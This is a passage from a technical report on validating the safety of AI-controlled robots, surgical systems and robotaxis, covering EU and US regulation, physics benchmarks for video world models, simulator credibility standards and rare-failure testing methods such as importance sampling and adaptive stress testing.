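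Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that can work at varying levels of autonomy must meet extra requirements. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and let someone correct it at all times. Safety software must also allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the maker or user keeps the records for a year. These records would help an investigator, but the limit on movement would do less to protect a person in the aisle, because a robot can pull the wrong box without leaving its permitted space.

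#### Unfinished guidance

Makers can use European standards to show that they meet the Regulation. But according to draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), in April 2026 the first list of standards under the new law had not appeared, existing standards covered AI only partly, and the official guide, which will not be binding, was unfinished.

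At the same meeting, France objected to a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, and France considers this incompatible with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Others argued that guards should not be the only acceptable protection. The group agreed that the draft needed work.

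Industry associations had asked that outside assessment of AI safety functions become compulsory no sooner than 24 months after the guide's AI chapter was completed. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. The July 2026 amendments kept the January 2027 date.

#### Out of the AI Act's main regime

Those amendments did change which law sets the AI requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus mentioned under surgical robots, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act.

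*AI omnibus* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that avoiding a double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the move concerning, because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards used to do. Workers lose no time if the Commission meets its deadline, since medical devices, which stayed under the AI Act, have the same August 2028 date. The criticism is stronger on substance, because how much protection workers get depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

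The box-pulling network may or may not come under these requirements. Under the amended AI Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risk or if its failure endangers people. The network seems to fit the second description, but the amendment's preamble says that software solely for automation or efficiency does not perform a safety function, and a maker will probably rely on that passage.

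### The employer's duty in the United States

No American agency approves a warehouse robot before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots, but its rules on guarding machines, operating powered trucks and shutting off power during maintenance can all apply.

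Where no specific rule fits, OSHA can use the Act's general duty clause. It must then show that a hazard existed, that the employer or the industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. R15.06 and R15.08 are voluntary, but OSHA can use them to help show that the industry recognised a hazard. The clause works well for a missing fence or a scanner with too short a range, but badly for a novel situation, because an employer can argue that nobody had recognised the hazard before the accident.

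The employer can manage some of the risks. A warehouse manager knows when the floor is wet and which pallets are heavy, and can slow the robots down or close an aisle. If the manual states that a 3.22-metre setting assumes a dry floor and a light load, the manager can take precautions in other conditions. But the manager can't tell which stacks a grasping network will misjudge, and no American rule requires the maker to measure that before the robot arrives. A buyer can ask for test results in the contract or keep people away from the stacks.

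## Experiments on how well learned models predict the physical world

Makers have to run experiments to show buyers or regulators how well their models predict stacks, traffic or tissue. Some experiments give the model the start of a physical event, such as a fall or a collision, and compare its prediction with the correct result. Others run the same robot policy in a learned simulator and on a real robot, and compare the success rates. Video models released in 2026 still get much of basic mechanics wrong. Learned simulators have done better at ranking robot policies, but the published comparisons mostly concern whether a robot put an object in the right place, not whether it could hurt someone.

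### A catalogue of faults

In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated scenes with six video models and sorted the mistakes by type. Five models continued recorded drives from a public dataset, and the sixth produced 100 scenes of a robot arm at work. AI judges scored the results from 1 to 4, where 4 meant a realistic scene.

| Criterion | Example of a fault | Range of model scores |
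|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | A truck has an odd shape | 2.2–2.6 |
| Temporal consistency | A blue car suddenly appears from the back of a truck | 1.8–2.2 |
| Physical conformity | Traffic lights float in the air | 2.3–3.0 |
| Traffic adherence (driving only) | A truck crosses while its signal changes from red straight to green | 1.9–2.7 |
| Condition consistency | The instruction is to take an object out of a pot, but only the lid moves | 3.0–3.2 |

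No model averaged as high as 3. All six had their lowest or joint lowest score on temporal consistency, which is a serious weakness when a parked van blocks the view. If a car can appear from nowhere in a model's predictions, a pedestrian who walks behind the van may also vanish from them.

Baraldi and colleagues also tested three robot-control systems, which are closer to policies than to world models. One of them, Octo, grasped the right object in 46.5% of simulated tasks based on standard examples, but in only 9.3% of tasks with new instructions. Another, RT-1-X, did better with new instructions, rising from 9.1% to 14.7%.

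The scores are a poor guide to current models because developers have replaced most of the systems tested. Baraldi and colleagues also accept that human graders are more reliable than AI judges. The list of faults is still useful to an assessor, because objects continue to appear from nowhere in videos generated by 2026 models.

### Physics tests of 2026 models

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 40 experiments, such as dropping a ball or melting ice in a glass. Each model made four videos of each experiment from a starting picture and a written description, for a total of 1,280 videos. Software then tracked the objects and checked the result against a physical law. In free fall, for example, the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time.

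The score for each video is

S = 0.15C + 0.85P

C measures whether the objects remain present and continuous, and P measures how accurate the physics is. Both run from 0 to 100, and P counts as zero if C is below 80. The best model, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76, and the worst averaged 18.81. Scores varied even more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Best model | Average of eight models |
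|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Sliding objects of different mass | 98.5 | 62.7 |
| An object toppling over an edge | 66.5 | 27.0 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Collision of equal masses | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Sliding up a rough slope and back | 28.8 | 14.9 |

Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, so C contributed between 12 and 15 points to the average of 26.6. The physics score was therefore only about 14 to 17 out of 100. The videos showed a continuous, recognisable ball, but it fell incorrectly.

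The good results for sliding also need to be treated with caution, because a model that ignored mass would pass. As with the sliding cartons earlier, mass does not affect the correct result. *Principia* (2026) gives examples of videos in which blocks of different mass move the same or similar distances after a collision or a push from a spring, although mass should make a difference in these cases. A warehouse planner that relied on such a model could not tell heavy boxes from light ones.

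The score measures how close a video's physics is to correct, on a scale that Gao and colleagues chose, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the videos were correct. In one pendulum task, for example, a 20% error earns half marks. The measuring software seems sound, since 480 animations with correct physics scored 97.5 on average. It ranked 52% of video pairs in the same order as a human grader did, while human graders agreed with each other on 57%. People evidently find it hard to judge physics by eye, which is a good reason to measure it.

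#### Comparison with real recordings

The Physics-IQ benchmark tests models against videos of 66 real experiments, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A model has to generate the next five seconds of an experiment, and software compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated video and in the recording. A model gets full marks if its video differs from the recording no more than the two real takes differ from each other.

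Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark and found unclear descriptions for 69 of its 198 test videos. One description left out the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck. Fifty-nine videos, including some of those 69, contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After they corrected the benchmark, the best of six models scored 34.8 out of 100 and the worst 25.3, and the model that had ranked first fell to third. A maker that chose a model using the original ranking might have chosen a different one using the corrected ranking.

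Comparing a prediction with a single recording can also penalize a model whose physics is right. A stack of boxes may be able to fall left or right, and a model that predicts one side scores lower if the recording shows the other. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

#### Masses and speeds outside the training data

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether video models learn general physical laws. They trained models on simulated balls that moved, fell and collided, so they knew exactly which sizes and speeds the models had seen. The models predicted very accurately within that range and much less accurately outside it, and neither larger models nor more data solved the problem. The models appeared to copy the closest training example.

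That result is two years old and comes from simple scenes, but tests of commercial models can't easily replace it. Outsiders don't know which masses and speeds the training videos contained, so they can't tell whether a model that predicts well has learned a general rule or has seen similar cases. *Apple-π* (2026) provides some newer evidence, since video models did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. A robotaxi maker knows its own training data, so it could, for example, leave out all recordings above a certain speed and then test the model on them.

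#### Possible and impossible events

IntPhys 2 contains videos of possible and impossible events, such as a solid object stopping at an obstacle or passing through it. Researchers often test a model on it by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% accuracy for a version of Meta's V-JEPA 2, where guessing would give 50%. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), several models scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

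Results depend heavily on the choice of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 41% for V-JEPA 2 with a linear probe and 78% with a probe that combines information across time. Shuffling the frames cut the higher figure by 24 points, so the order of events mattered.

A successful probe shows that a model contains useful information, but a planner relies on the model's predictions. *Time-JEPA* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compares the model's prediction errors on the possible and impossible videos in each pair. The original V-JEPA had a larger error on the impossible video in only 51% of 2,048 pairs from another benchmark. Extra training with physical measurements raised this to 58%.

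Most of these tests use general video models that take written descriptions as input, not steering commands or grip forces. Low scores are therefore weak evidence about a robotaxi's trajectory forecaster, which works with positions and speeds. But they undermine any safety argument that a model must have learned physics because its developer trained it on a large amount of video.

### How small errors grow

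A planner applies its model many times in a row, and each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the last one. Suppose that every step adds an error of at most e and multiplies any existing error by at most L. If E(k) is the error after k steps, then

E(k + 1) ≤ L × E(k) + e

Starting with no error, the total after H steps is at most

e + Le + L²e + … + L^(H−1)e = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If a model forecasts a cyclist's position in steps of 0.1 seconds, with a one-step error of 0.05 metres and a growth factor of 1.1, the error bound after 20 steps (two seconds) is about 2.9 metres, which is most of the width of a traffic lane. A robotaxi at 50 km/h needs about 2.8 seconds to stop, based on the figures used earlier, so it has to forecast at least 28 steps ahead.

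| Growth factor L | Bound after 20 steps | Bound after 28 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 m | 0.47 m |
| 1.0 | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 1.1 | 2.9 m | 6.7 m |
| 1.2 | 9.3 m | 41 m |

The growth factor L depends on the situation as well as the model. It is below 1 when disturbances die away, for example when a driver keeps steering back to the middle of the lane. It is above 1 for a box tipping over its edge, because a slight difference in tilt quickly grows. When L is 1, the errors add up to H × e.

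This bound is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel. If L is 1 and the errors are random and independent, with a typical size of 0.05 metres, the total after 20 steps is usually around 0.22 metres. The bound can also be too low, because it assumes that e stays the same throughout the rollout. A maker normally measures e on recorded scenes, but after ten steps the model is working from a scene it generated itself, which may look unlike anything in its training data.

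As expected, models in *Apple-π* generally did worse when an event involved several physical laws in sequence. For example, when a box slides off a shelf, falls and hits another box, its speed at the end of the slide determines how it falls. Baraldi and colleagues attribute one model's fairly good score partly to its short videos of eight frames. However, the highest score went to a model that can generate 129 frames and receives extra information about the scene's layout, so length isn't the only factor.

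A planner can limit the growth by replanning from fresh sensor readings after each command, as the left-turn planner does. This works only while the machine can still change course, so it does not help a car that is already too close to stop or a robot that has pulled out the box holding up the stack.

### Why planning selects the model's errors

Even a model whose errors average zero can mislead a planner. Suppose a surgical robot can choose between one familiar pull, for which its model correctly predicts a peak tension of 3.0 newtons, and 100 unfamiliar pulls. Each unfamiliar pull would produce 3.5 newtons, but the model's predictions for these pulls have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons.

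The model will underestimate the tension of some unfamiliar pulls. The lowest of 100 predictions for unfamiliar pulls averages about 2.2 newtons, so the robot will almost certainly reject the familiar pull and choose one that stretches the tissue more. With 1,000 unfamiliar pulls, the lowest prediction falls to about 1.9 newtons, while the real tension stays at 3.5. Searching more options therefore makes the chosen action look better without making it safer, an effect statisticians call the optimiser's curse.

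The curse is worst where training data is sparse, because prediction errors are larger there. Only 2% of clips in the rectal cancer recordings showed excessive tension, so a model trained on them would be least reliable for pulls with excessive tension, which are the ones that matter most.

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. If the robot adds three standard deviations to each prediction for an unfamiliar pull, the best of the 100 rises from 2.2 to 3.7 newtons, and the robot chooses the familiar pull. MOPO, a training method that Wang and colleagues list among the defences against model error, uses such a penalty. But the robot has to estimate the standard deviation, and if it estimates 0.1 newtons instead of 0.5, the penalised figure is only 2.5 newtons and the robot makes the same mistake.

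A maker can detect the problem by comparing predicted and measured tension for the pulls that the planner chooses. If the measured tension is usually higher on those pulls, but the errors average zero on randomly chosen pulls, the planner is selecting pulls for which the model underestimates tension. During development, a company that tries 1,000 versions of a policy in a simulator and keeps the one with the best score has probably also selected for the simulator's mistakes. It should test that version again on a real machine, or at least in a different simulator.

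### The hardest physics in each sector

**Other road users' reactions.** Predicting how a car moves under braking is easier than predicting whether its driver will brake. Suppose an oncoming car is 40 metres away at 50 km/h. In 2.5 seconds it will be about 5 metres away if the driver keeps going, or 18 metres away if the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a model trained to minimise the average squared error predicts about 12 metres. Neither outcome would leave that gap, but a planner might treat it as large enough for a left turn.

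A model can avoid this by giving each possible future its own probability. Testing those probabilities is harder, because each recording shows only how one driver responded to one manoeuvre. A simulator can supply other responses, but they come from its own model of drivers. Baraldi and colleagues put copies of one driving model in several simulated cars and saw one car collide with another. A model that works well among recorded human drivers may therefore behave differently when surrounding vehicles react to it.

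**Friction and contact.** Contact between solid objects can change suddenly from sticking to slipping. Two fingers that each press on a box with force N can hold it by friction only if

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction, m the mass of the box and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a 2-kilogram box and a pressing force of 25 newtons, μ has to be at least 0.39. The robot holds the box at 0.40 and drops it at 0.38. A camera may not reveal the difference between dry cardboard and cardboard with a film of dust, so a model with a tiny average error in μ can still be completely wrong about the result.

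The low scores for the rough slope and for collisions suggest that general video models are a poor source of this knowledge. A robot can get some of it directly by lifting the box a centimetre and checking for slip before carrying the box over an aisle.

**Soft tissue.** The earlier calculation of how long a surgeon has to react used a constant stiffness, but soft tissue usually becomes stiffer as it stretches. Researchers often describe this with an exponential curve. In an invented example, the tension in newtons after a stretch of x millimetres is

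T = 0.5(e^(0.3x) − 1)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A 5-millimetre stretch gives 1.7 newtons. A model that had seen only small stretches might expect 10 millimetres to give twice as much, or 3.5 newtons. The real figure is 9.5 newtons. If the tissue tears at 5 newtons, it tears at 8 millimetres, before the pull is complete.

Tearing also permanently changes the tissue's shape and attachments, so a model fitted to intact tissue no longer applies. Blood can then block the camera's view. None of the 40 tasks in the test by Gao and colleagues involves living tissue, so a high score on them would be almost no evidence that a model can predict what happens in surgery.

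### Learned simulators against real robots

The most useful evidence for a simulator comes from running the same policies in it and in reality. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports such a comparison. The researchers adapted Veo, a video generator, to predict what four cameras would show as a robot carried out its planned movements. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tabletop tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

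For familiar scenes, the researchers used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. They then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and built the same scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least and unfamiliar objects most, with a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real success rates.

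The videos also showed why the policy failed, which is easier for an engineer to act on than a success rate. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

The simulator's success rates were lower than the real ones throughout, and it had trouble ranking policies on unfamiliar objects, partly because all the policies did badly on them. The correlation of 0.86 is also very uncertain if it rests on only four points, one for each kind of change, because a standard 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.6 to nearly 1.

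*WorldEval* (2025) reports that results from a learned simulator, trained on 1,400 recorded robot movements, correlated strongly with results from more than 1,000 real trials. Another AI model classified each simulated attempt as a success or failure, which adds a possible source of error. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) applies the same approach to surgical policies, using a research version of the da Vinci robot for the real trials.

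A simulator's predicted success rates can correlate with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of simulated trials and 55%, 75% and 95% of real ones, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is 25 points too low. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* therefore also measures the mean bias error, the average of simulated success minus real success, which is −25 points in this example. Both that paper and the Veo study use a ranking measure that penalises a simulator for placing a worse policy above a better one, with a larger penalty when the policies' real performance differs more.

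Ranking policies is enough for a developer choosing which one to improve, but a safety case usually needs an absolute figure, such as how often the robot will knock a glass off the table. A simulator that understates a robot's success, for example by making it drop too many objects, could still underestimate how often the robot will hit people.

The number of trials also limits what the Veo study can show. If a policy causes an injury once in 10,000 attempts, 1,600 real trials would contain 0.16 injuries on average. Even perfect agreement between the simulated and real results would reveal very little about whether the simulator predicts such injuries correctly. Makers also use simulators to search for dangerous behaviour, and they can then confirm each failure on a real robot without knowing exactly how often it occurs.

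### When a simulator may count as evidence

A simulator can be accurate enough to support one claim but not another. Suppose track tests show that a car sometimes needs a metre more to stop than its simulator predicts. At 40 km/h, the simulated car stops about 4 metres short of the pedestrian beside the parked van, so the claim that the car stops in time holds even with the extra metre. At 45 km/h, the simulated margin is only about 0.7 metres, which is less than the error, so the simulator can't support the claim. A credibility assessment therefore has to compare the simulator's error with the margin for each claim.

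#### ASME V&V 40

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. It ties the amount of evidence to the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

| Step | Example for a retraction robot |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the robot keep the tension in bowel below the level that tears it? |
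| Context of use | The simulator replaces half the planned tests on animal tissue |
| Model influence | Medium, because the other half of the tests still take place |
| Decision consequence | High, because a wrong answer could lead to a torn bowel |
| Credibility goals | Close agreement with measured tension, including in scarred tissue |

The maker then has to verify that the software solves its equations correctly, for example by making the time steps smaller and seeing whether the answer changes. The maker also has to validate the simulator by comparing it with physical measurements, and estimate how uncertainty in inputs such as stiffness affects the result. Finally, the maker has to judge applicability, meaning how relevant the validation tests are to the intended use. A simulator that closely matches experiments on healthy pig bowel may still have low applicability to inflamed human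 bowel.

Under V&V 40, the maker proposes the accuracy goals and explains why they are adequate, because the standard doesn't set a numerical requirement. A regulator therefore has to challenge the goals as well as the results.

#### The FDA's guidance on computational modelling

The FDA's guidance, finalized in November 2023, builds on V&V 40. It describes eight categories of evidence, including code checks and comparisons with bench tests, with measurements in living bodies, and with data from groups of patients. Under the guidance, fitting a model to data (calibration) provides some support but is different from validation on separate data. A tissue simulator tuned to reproduce ten pulls will match those ten, so the maker needs other pulls to test it.

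The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. It would apply to a conventional simulation of stretched tissue, but not to a video generator trained on videos of surgery. The maker of a learned simulator could follow the same steps voluntarily, but would have difficulty with verification, which checks that a model solves its equations correctly, because the network has no equations of tissue mechanics to solve.

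Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator can carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. For example, an engineer can write down that a formula holds for stretches below 8 millimetres, but nobody can yet write an equally clear limit for what a video model has learned about bowel.

#### The UN driving rules

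London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* says that to show a simulation is credible under the UN framework, makers must describe the scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty of their tools. They must also estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The rules set no fixed level of accuracy, and the quality expected is in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, and so has an interest in reading the rules as demanding.

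A June 2026 proposal to amend the draft rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add a paragraph requiring makers to document the scope and limitations of each set of tools. This would help when a maker uses several simulators, since one may model lidar in fog well but treat every driver as perfectly attentive, while another may model inattentive drivers well but lidar in fog poorly. According to a European Commission proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, an authority that runs its own confirmatory tests in simulation should keep them within the tools' scope and capability.

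That restriction is sensible, but makers want simulators partly for events that are too rare or dangerous to stage, and those events have the fewest real measurements for validation. A maker can test the parts separately, for example by comparing simulated and real braking on wet roads and simulated and real radar returns in spray. It would still have to argue that the parts behave the same way together.

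Regulators have not agreed on how much evidence is enough. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a report on a workshop about extending virtual tests to other vehicle rules, lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the subjects that still need agreement. Without agreed levels, two authorities could reach different decisions about the same one-metre error.

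According to Siemens, another supplier of simulation software, the credibility assessment also covers how a company manages its models and simulations. Rädsch and colleagues found an example of why this is necessary. With the original Physics-IQ descriptions and the team's corrected recordings, OpenAI's video model Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 but averaged 15.7 in April 2026, under the same product name. A maker that uses another company's model as a simulator would need to use a fixed version or repeat the validation whenever the supplier changed the model.

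## Simulated tests of rare and unseen situations

Even when a simulator matches a thousand recorded events, its maker may not know how well it predicts one that nobody has recorded. Makers therefore use simulation to look for failures that have not happened yet, as well as to retest known ones. They need a simulated world in which such failures can occur, and a way to find them without running the simulator for decades. Estimating how often these failures would happen in the real world is usually harder than finding them.

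### Five kinds of test world

Developers can use five kinds of simulation to test what a robotaxi does when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and they often combine them.

| Test world | How it works | Use with the parked van | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | Recorded traffic moves exactly as it did on the day | Check that new software still brakes for a pedestrian a car met last year | Nobody reacts if the car behaves differently |
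| Scripted scenario | An engineer sets positions, speeds and triggers | Vary the pedestrian's distance from 5 to 30 metres | It contains only what the engineer thought of |
| Physics engine | Equations calculate motion and contact | Brake on a wet road with worn tyres | It needs the right friction and mass, and has no model of people |
| Reconstructed scene | Software builds a 3D copy of a real street from recordings | Put a pedestrian behind a van on a street where the car will work | The picture breaks down away from the recorded route |
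| Generated world | A learned model produces new sensor data as the car drives | Try a van with mirrored sides, in snow | It can look right and be physically wrong |

Reconstructed scenes usually rely on Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs. According to kashyap7x, these reconstructions typically extend only a few metres around the vehicle, so objects may be blurred or missing if a robotaxi swerves. A generator can fill the gaps and add things that weren't in the recording. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a driving simulator from the chip company Nvidia, gives the example of a car with a mattress on its roof.

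Generated driving worlds usually combine a traffic model, which determines how each road user moves, with a video model, which then produces what the sensors would receive. If the traffic model is wrong, the output may look realistic but show drivers behaving in ways that real drivers would not.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It is built from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that was trained on a large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further for driving, so that it produces both camera images and lidar data suited to Waymo's sensors. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own drives covers a limited range of situations, and that Genie's broader training lets engineers explore situations the fleet has never encountered.

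The engineer can begin with a recorded drive, an ordinary dashcam video or a written description. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar images as the robotaxi evades it. There are three ways to control what happens:

- **Driving action.** The engineer changes the robotaxi's movements, and the model generates what its sensors would then receive. Waymo uses this to ask whether the car could safely have kept going in a place where it yielded.
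- **Scene layout.** The engineer can alter the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, for example by placing a pedestrian behind a van.
- **Text.** A written prompt changes the weather or time of day, or creates a whole scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

Long scenes take more computation and are harder to keep stable, so Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for events such as negotiating a narrow lane.

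Waymo published sample videos and interactive lidar scenes and said that the model maintains good realism. It shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The announcement also has no figures for how closely generated lidar matches real lidar or how often generated road users behave implausibly. It does not compare the robotaxi's driving in a real event with its driving in a generated copy of that event, which would be the most useful evidence for a safety case.

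The rarest scenes are the hardest to check. Waymo can compare generated rain with recorded rain, but a fleet that almost never encounters elephants has little or no real lidar data on them. The dashcam conversions are easier to trust because they start from real images, but the model still has to generate the lidar readings and everything outside the dashcam's view. The question about yielding is also hard to check, because the recording shows only how the other driver reacted to a car that yielded.

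*Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Google released a newer Genie model in October. If Waymo moves its simulator to the new model, it will need to repeat its validation.

### Simulators for other machines and makers

The Chinese company Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, has published a fuller account of its simulator in *Apollo World* (2026). Each simulated road user has a goal and responds to the robotaxi and other road users. The simulator generates data for ten cameras and four lidars and passes it to the same software that drives Baidu's real robotaxis. The software's steering and braking commands then determine the next scene. In one test, the rider of a two-wheeler backs up as the robotaxi approaches. Baidu also simulates whole trips, such as four routes from a Hong Kong hotel, without resetting the traffic between encounters,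 so a mistake in an early encounter can cause trouble in later ones.

Unlike Waymo, Baidu published measurements of how closely its generated sensor data matched real data. On ten-second clips, the generated lidar points differed from the real ones by about 0.33 metres on a standard measure of distance between two sets of points. An error of that size could matter when a car is squeezing past a parked van, but would hardly matter when it is detecting a truck 60 metres ahead. The driving tests are demonstrations, with no crash rates or comparison with the same events on real roads.

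Baidu's simulated drivers are harder to judge. Baidu trained them with a penalty for collisions, and when a predicted movement would cause one, a fallback planner looks for a safer alternative. These measures remove absurd behaviour but may also remove the inattentive drivers who cause real crashes. Engineers can ask for more aggressive driving or switch the fallback off. *Apollo World* acknowledges that Baidu still lacks a reliable evaluation model, which would have to distinguish the robotaxi's errors from unrealistic responses by the simulated traffic.

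Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, a surgical simulator, is also a video generator and, like Nvidia's driving simulator, builds on the company's Cosmos model. It is convenient for comparing surgical policies, but engineers can't easily use it to simulate an unusual kind of tissue. In a physics engine, they could lower the tension at which tissue tears from 5 newtons to 3 and rerun every pull, but a video generator has no such setting. It can show a realistic tear only if it has learned what tears look like and what causes them, and recordings of competent surgery contain few examples.

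Pathak and Muthusamy's box-picking simulator is a physics engine in which engineers can change any mass or friction value, but the system varies only the hidden depth of the boxes, in ten random runs. If a stack collapses only at depths that come up in one run in 20, ten runs will miss the danger 60% of the time. Engineers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. More runs would not reveal dangers from uneven weights, because every simulated box has the same density.

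### Why plain sampling takes so long

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw situations at random, as often as they occur in real traffic, and count the failures. If k of n runs fail, the estimate is k/n. For a small failure probability p, the typical error is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Setting that to 10% gives

n = 100/p

which amounts to waiting for about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, the maker needs 100 million runs. At 30 seconds each, they add up to 95 years of driving. A thousand computers working in real time could finish in five weeks, but the maker might have to start again after the next software update. Even then, the estimate would fall within 10% of the truth only about two times in three. Raising that to 95% would take about 384 million runs.

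#### Importance sampling

A tester can save most of this effort by making dangerous situations more common than they really are and giving each result less weight to compensate. This is importance sampling, and its estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Here xᵢ is the situation in run i, and I is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. P is the situation's probability in real traffic, and q is its probability in the test.

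For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out one in every 10,000 times the car passes a parked van, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians, so p is one in a million. The tester makes a pedestrian step out in half the runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the car hits about 100 pedestrians, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million. An equally precise estimate would take about 100 million ordinary runs.

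The method gives unreliable estimates if the test makes some failures rarer by mistake, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) examines in language models. Suppose the car also hits a cyclist in one pass in a million, but the test makes those crashes ten times rarer than in real traffic. Each one then has a weight of 10. The chance of seeing one in 20,000 runs is only 0.2%, so the tester will nearly always report one failure in a million passes, half the true rate. If a cyclist crash does occur in the test, it adds 500 in a million to the estimate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a maker that runs the test only once can't rely on that average.

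*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) suggests using the same correction when makers choose difficult conditions for test drives on real roads.

#### Subset simulation

Another method approaches a rare failure in stages. It writes the probability as a product of larger ones:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × …

Each event F is a closer approach to failure than the one before. A tester might simulate the car passing the van 1,000 times, keep the 100 passes in which it came nearest to a pedestrian, vary them slightly to make 1,000 new passes, and repeat. If the closest tenth are kept each time, and the closest tenth in the sixth round are collisions, the probability of a collision, p, is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The six rounds take about 6,000 runs and give a typical error of at least 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million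 runs to reduce the error to 23%.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes the views of industry practitioners, reports that they already use similar techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables. Subset simulation also needs near misses to guide its search towards failures. A car that mistakes a mirrored van for open road may drive normally in one run and hit the van in the next, without any near misses in between.

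### Searching for an example

A developer who wants to fix a fault may not need its exact probability. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed in the 2010s for aircraft collision-avoidance software, looks for the most likely way to cause a failure. A learning program disturbs the simulation step by step. Its score for a run is

Σ log P(aₜ) if there is a collision, or Σ log P(aₜ) − α − c·d if there is not

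where aₜ is the disturbance at step t, d is the closest the vehicles came, and α and c are penalties the tester chooses. The program therefore learns to cause collisions while keeping its disturbances as plausible as it can.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the test program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At 50 metres, the errors along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which rules out only failure rates above about 0.15% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 new runs.

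Those collisions tended to follow one pattern. A second method, which repeatedly retrained a generator on its most dangerous attempts, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and needed less improbable errors. Neither method's collision percentage estimates how often crashes would happen in ordinary driving, because both programs were designed to cause crashes. The pattern found by adaptive stress testing did not depend on an exact cut-in point, since every run still ended in a collision when the researchers moved that point 5 metres either way.

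Warner and colleagues based the errors on a safety requirement instead of measurements of a real sensor. They reason that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model treats the error in each reading as independent of the last, which weakens this argument. A slightly misaligned sensor could place the other vehicle too far away in every reading for hours, while independent errors, at ten readings a second, would do so for two seconds in a row only about once in a million tries.

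### From staged crashes to a crash rate

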